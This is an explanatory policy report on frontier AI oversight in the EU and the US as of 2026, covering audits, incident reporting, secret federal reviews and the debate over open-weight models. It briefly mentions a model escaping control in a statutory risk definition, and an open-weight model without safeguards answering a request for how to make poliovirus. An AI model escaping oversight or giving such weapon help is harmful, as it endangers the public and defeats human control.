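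The European Commission's 2025 guidelines also deny the exemption to models whose licences forbid commercial use or exclude companies with many users. Meta's Llama licences and Mistral's terms for Mistral Large 2 would both disqualify their models. The exemption therefore mainly helps developers of smaller models with permissive licences. Some of these developers, like the Apertus project, already disclose far more than the Act requires.

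Open-source developers still have to publish the summary of training content. The official template requires developers to list the main datasets and the most heavily scraped websites, but not to release the data. An author could learn from the summary that a developer had scraped a certain site, but not whether a particular book was in the training data.

Above the threshold, developers must also test their models, reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators. Charnock and colleagues note that "appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art or "other more innovative processes", and that the code doesn't specify which methods of access each involves. They interpret the three terms as black-box, grey-box and white-box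 access respectively. A developer that only lets evaluators send queries could therefore argue that it already follows best practice.

Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025. A company that doesn't sign still has the same legal duties, but must show in another way that it meets them.

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. The maximum fine of 3 per cent of revenue would be about $138 million for Anthropic, based on its 2025 revenue. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but for an open-weight model this would stop only further distribution by the developer.

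### What the three state laws have in common

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois law as closely following SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act. All three laws center on a frontier AI framework, in which a large developer explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. By the time it releases a new model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part.

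These laws cover only a small part of what auditors might want to examine. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also have helped to create a weapon of mass destruction, acted without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or serious crime, or escaped control. This definition excludes a biased hiring tool and a clinic's chatbot that tells one patient to take a dangerous dose.

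Publishing a model's weights counts as deploying it under the Illinois law, which defines "deploy" as making a model available for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". The law makes one practical allowance for open release by requiring a framework to cover the security only of unreleased weights. Letting outsiders evaluate a model doesn't count as deploying it, so a developer can give auditors early access without first publishing a transparency report.

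The Illinois definition excludes dangerous information that is already public in a similar form, but only if it comes from a source "other than a foundation model". OpenAI defended publishing gpt-oss partly by comparing it with other open-weight models. On a plain reading, that comparison wouldn't exclude a risk from the definition, which makes it harder for open-weight developers to excuse a series of releases that are each slightly more dangerous than the last.

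The revenue threshold leaves out some developers of strong models. A company counts as large only if it and its affiliates together took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. DeepSeek earned about $71 million in the first seven months of 2026. Even if it earned $83 million, September's rate, in each of the remaining five months, its total for the year would be about $490 million, just under the threshold. Alibaba is far above it, but an American state would struggle to collect a fine from a Chinese company without assets in the United States.

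### The Illinois audit

Illinois requires large developers to undergo an annual audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that California and New York have no such requirement. It applies from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later.

The auditor must have access to everything "reasonably necessary", including the unredacted versions of documents the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to work on its premises and can forbid copying or note-taking. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describes any important departures and assesses the developer's internal controls. An auditor would presumably need the records of a release decision to check whether the developer followed its own process for making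 it.

However, the audit tests whether a developer follows a framework that the developer wrote itself. A company that promises to consult outside experts "where appropriate" can comply more easily than one that promises four weeks of testing by a named laboratory. The law also doesn't specify how much of the company's account the auditor must verify independently, so some audits may provide only limited assurance.

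Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the audit's result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, who will probably want to be hired again.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. State officials are also entitled only to a redacted copy. This weakens an advantage of confidential audits, that a regulator can see evidence the public can't.

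The state also receives information that the public doesn't. Large developers must regularly send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. These reports are exempt from freedom-of-information requests. The initial incident report needs only the date, a short description and the reason the incident qualifies, so it need not include the logs an investigator would want.

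Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the law. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) lists failure to have the audit done among the breaches that can lead to a fine. The maximum fine for a repeat violation is $3 million, which Anthropic takes in about every 23 minutes at its third-quarter rate. The fines alone are therefore unlikely to deter the largest companies, though a company could lose customers after a public finding that it broke its safety commitments.

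### The White House Accord

The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised "robust internal controls", an "independent external auditor" to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to review the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to its text, it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law.

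The original accord gave no dates. In December the companies agreed to hire an auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists two more deadlines, both on 31 January 2027. By then the companies must have minimum internal standards for the controls, and they aim for an independent board committee to have met to review compliance. They have no deadline for finishing an audit, and the commitments remain voluntary.

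A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor. The auditor may begin work before the company has settled the standards to be checked. Still, the accord calls for outside auditors a year earlier than Illinois does, and a company that has already hired one will find it harder to argue that audits are impractical.

The accord applies to companies and does not distinguish between open and closed models. It covers Meta and Nvidia, which publish some of their models. It does not cover any Chinese developer or Amazon, whose Ergo is the best American open-weight model.

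### A review whose rules are secret

The US government also reviews some models before release. In June 2026 Trump ordered officials to create a voluntary scheme. He had cancelled a signing event in May because he disliked an earlier version of the order. Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead" over China. Officials finished the framework by 1 August and presented it to leading companies three days later, but did not publish it.

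Public information about the framework comes mostly from unnamed sources. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a risk to national security, although a person familiar with the briefing said officials hadn't clearly defined either condition. A developer can submit a nearly finished model for up to 30 days before release. That is about 21 working days, close to the 20 that the EU's code treats as enough for most outside evaluations. During the review, the government would keep the model in a secure environment and restrict its use, even by the developer's own staff. The tests used to decide which models qualify may be classified.

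Open-weight models appear to be outside the scheme. Their developers avoid a delay, but some worry that customers will prefer closed models with apparent government approval. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* noted that companies left out of the briefing would have to decide whether to join without seeing the rules. MacCarthy calls the scheme "voluntary in name only", because the government could respond to a refusal with export controls or other measures.

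More than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish its AI framework, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter federal rules, argued that rules meant to protect the public can't work if only technology companies know them. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favours lighter regulation, feared an arbitrary licensing system negotiated in secret.

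Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, but there is much less reason to hide who qualifies, how long the review takes and what happens to a model that does badly. Without that information, an outsider who hears that a model went through the review can't tell what it passed or whether it could have failed.

### The proposed FRONTIER Act

In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress, which would replace much of this with public, binding rules. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office (2026) describes three tiers, each with all the duties of the tiers below it.

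| Tier | Who it covers | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Transparency reports and incident reports |
| Large | Also more than $50 million in revenue, and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in 36 months | Published framework, registration and an annual independent audit |
| Very large | Also more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending | Continuous assessment by a licensed verifier |

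*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, puts about five companies in the top tier. The bill's spending test would be better than the states' revenue test at covering open-weight developers that rely on investors' money. A company with $100 million in revenue that had spent $1.5 billion on development would need an annual audit under this bill but not under Illinois law.

The verifiers would have a harder job than the Illinois auditors because they would judge whether a company's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, as well as whether the company had followed its framework. They could see unredacted records at any time. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional suspension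 order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the secretary made a fresh finding.

Fines would reach $1 million per violation per day, and $10 million for defying an emergency order. Trahan's summary mentions no exemption for open-weight developers. But the emergency power applies to the developer, so an order would come too late if the model's weights were already public.

The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic AI risks. The bill's summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. If Congress weakened the bill's proposed audits before passing it, developers could have fewer duties than Illinois is due to impose in 2028.

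### Washington's debate over restricting open weights

In the summer of 2026, some administration officials suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open-weight models in retaliation for the alleged distillation of American ones. Nvidia and the new Little Tech Association campaigned against the idea, and MacCarthy thinks their success partly explains why the review scheme excludes open-weight models. The open letter that Microsoft published in July made a similar case against early restrictions.

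The reporter Tony Peng, quoted by MacCarthy, objects that weights spread around the world within minutes, so an American ban would bind legitimate companies and researchers while bad actors downloaded the model abroad. MacCarthy replies that governments ban many things that some people will still obtain, and that a ban would make a model much less attractive to ordinary businesses. As an example of the danger, he cites Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI, who asked a Chinese open-weight model without safeguards how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic and received an answer.

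That example shows that the model would answer the request, but not that the answer would have worked. Whether a restriction is worthwhile depends on the model's marginal risk and on how many malicious people it would keep from finding a copy. A ban might stop an impulsive amateur but probably not a foreign intelligence service.

A broad ban without an exemption for research would also hinder auditing. American researchers have learned a lot about DeepSeek's, Moonshot's and Z.ai's models by downloading them, and such a ban would make that work illegal while the models remained in use elsewhere.

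MacCarthy opposes a general ban and wants to bar only models that fail a safety review. He thinks that applying this rule to all models, foreign or domestic, would also give China a reason to cooperate on AI risks.

### How independent the government's testers are

CAISI, the American testing centre, has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its position is now less certain. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its director was hired and fired within days in April, and the replacement resigned after a few months. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

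Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, said three senior officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Critics fear the White House could change or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

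There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a result, but when the centre publishes nothing, outsiders have no results to check. This matters most for closed models. If the centre suppressed a finding about GLM-5.2, another laboratory could download the weights and find the same fault, but few others could repeat a confidential test of an unreleased American model.

A second government tester would be a useful check, but Britain's AISI has no legal right to test a company's model. When Anthropic declined to submit its latest model in September, Ruberry reported fears in Britain that only the US government would end up reviewing frontier AI. Anthropic promised METR "wide-ranging access" on the day of that report, so it was choosing its examiner rather than refusing all outside scrutiny. A developer can't choose who examines a model once it has published the weights.

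### What an auditor can now obtain

The table applies to a developer that is large enough to be covered by all these laws and willing to obey them. "Voluntary" means the developer can refuse an auditor, although the European Commission may be able to demand the same evidence for itself.

| Evidence | Closed developer | Open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Voluntary | Public |
| Safety framework and summaries of risk tests | Compulsory | Compulsory |
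| Training data | Summary compulsory in the EU; the data voluntary | The same |
| Full test results and records of release decisions | Voluntary; compulsory from 2028 where an Illinois audit needs them | The same |
| Filters and usage logs | Voluntary | Voluntary for the developer's own service; often unavailable elsewhere |
| Serious incidents | Brief report to officials compulsory; logs voluntary | The same, but the developer may never hear of incidents on other people's computers |

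A smaller open-weight developer may be exempt from almost all of these requirements. If its model took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, the state laws require a basic transparency report and incident reports, but no framework or audit.

The state laws also don't cover a company that only hosts or uses someone else's model. In a case like the clinic's, they wouldn't require the clinic or the host to keep its records or hand them over.
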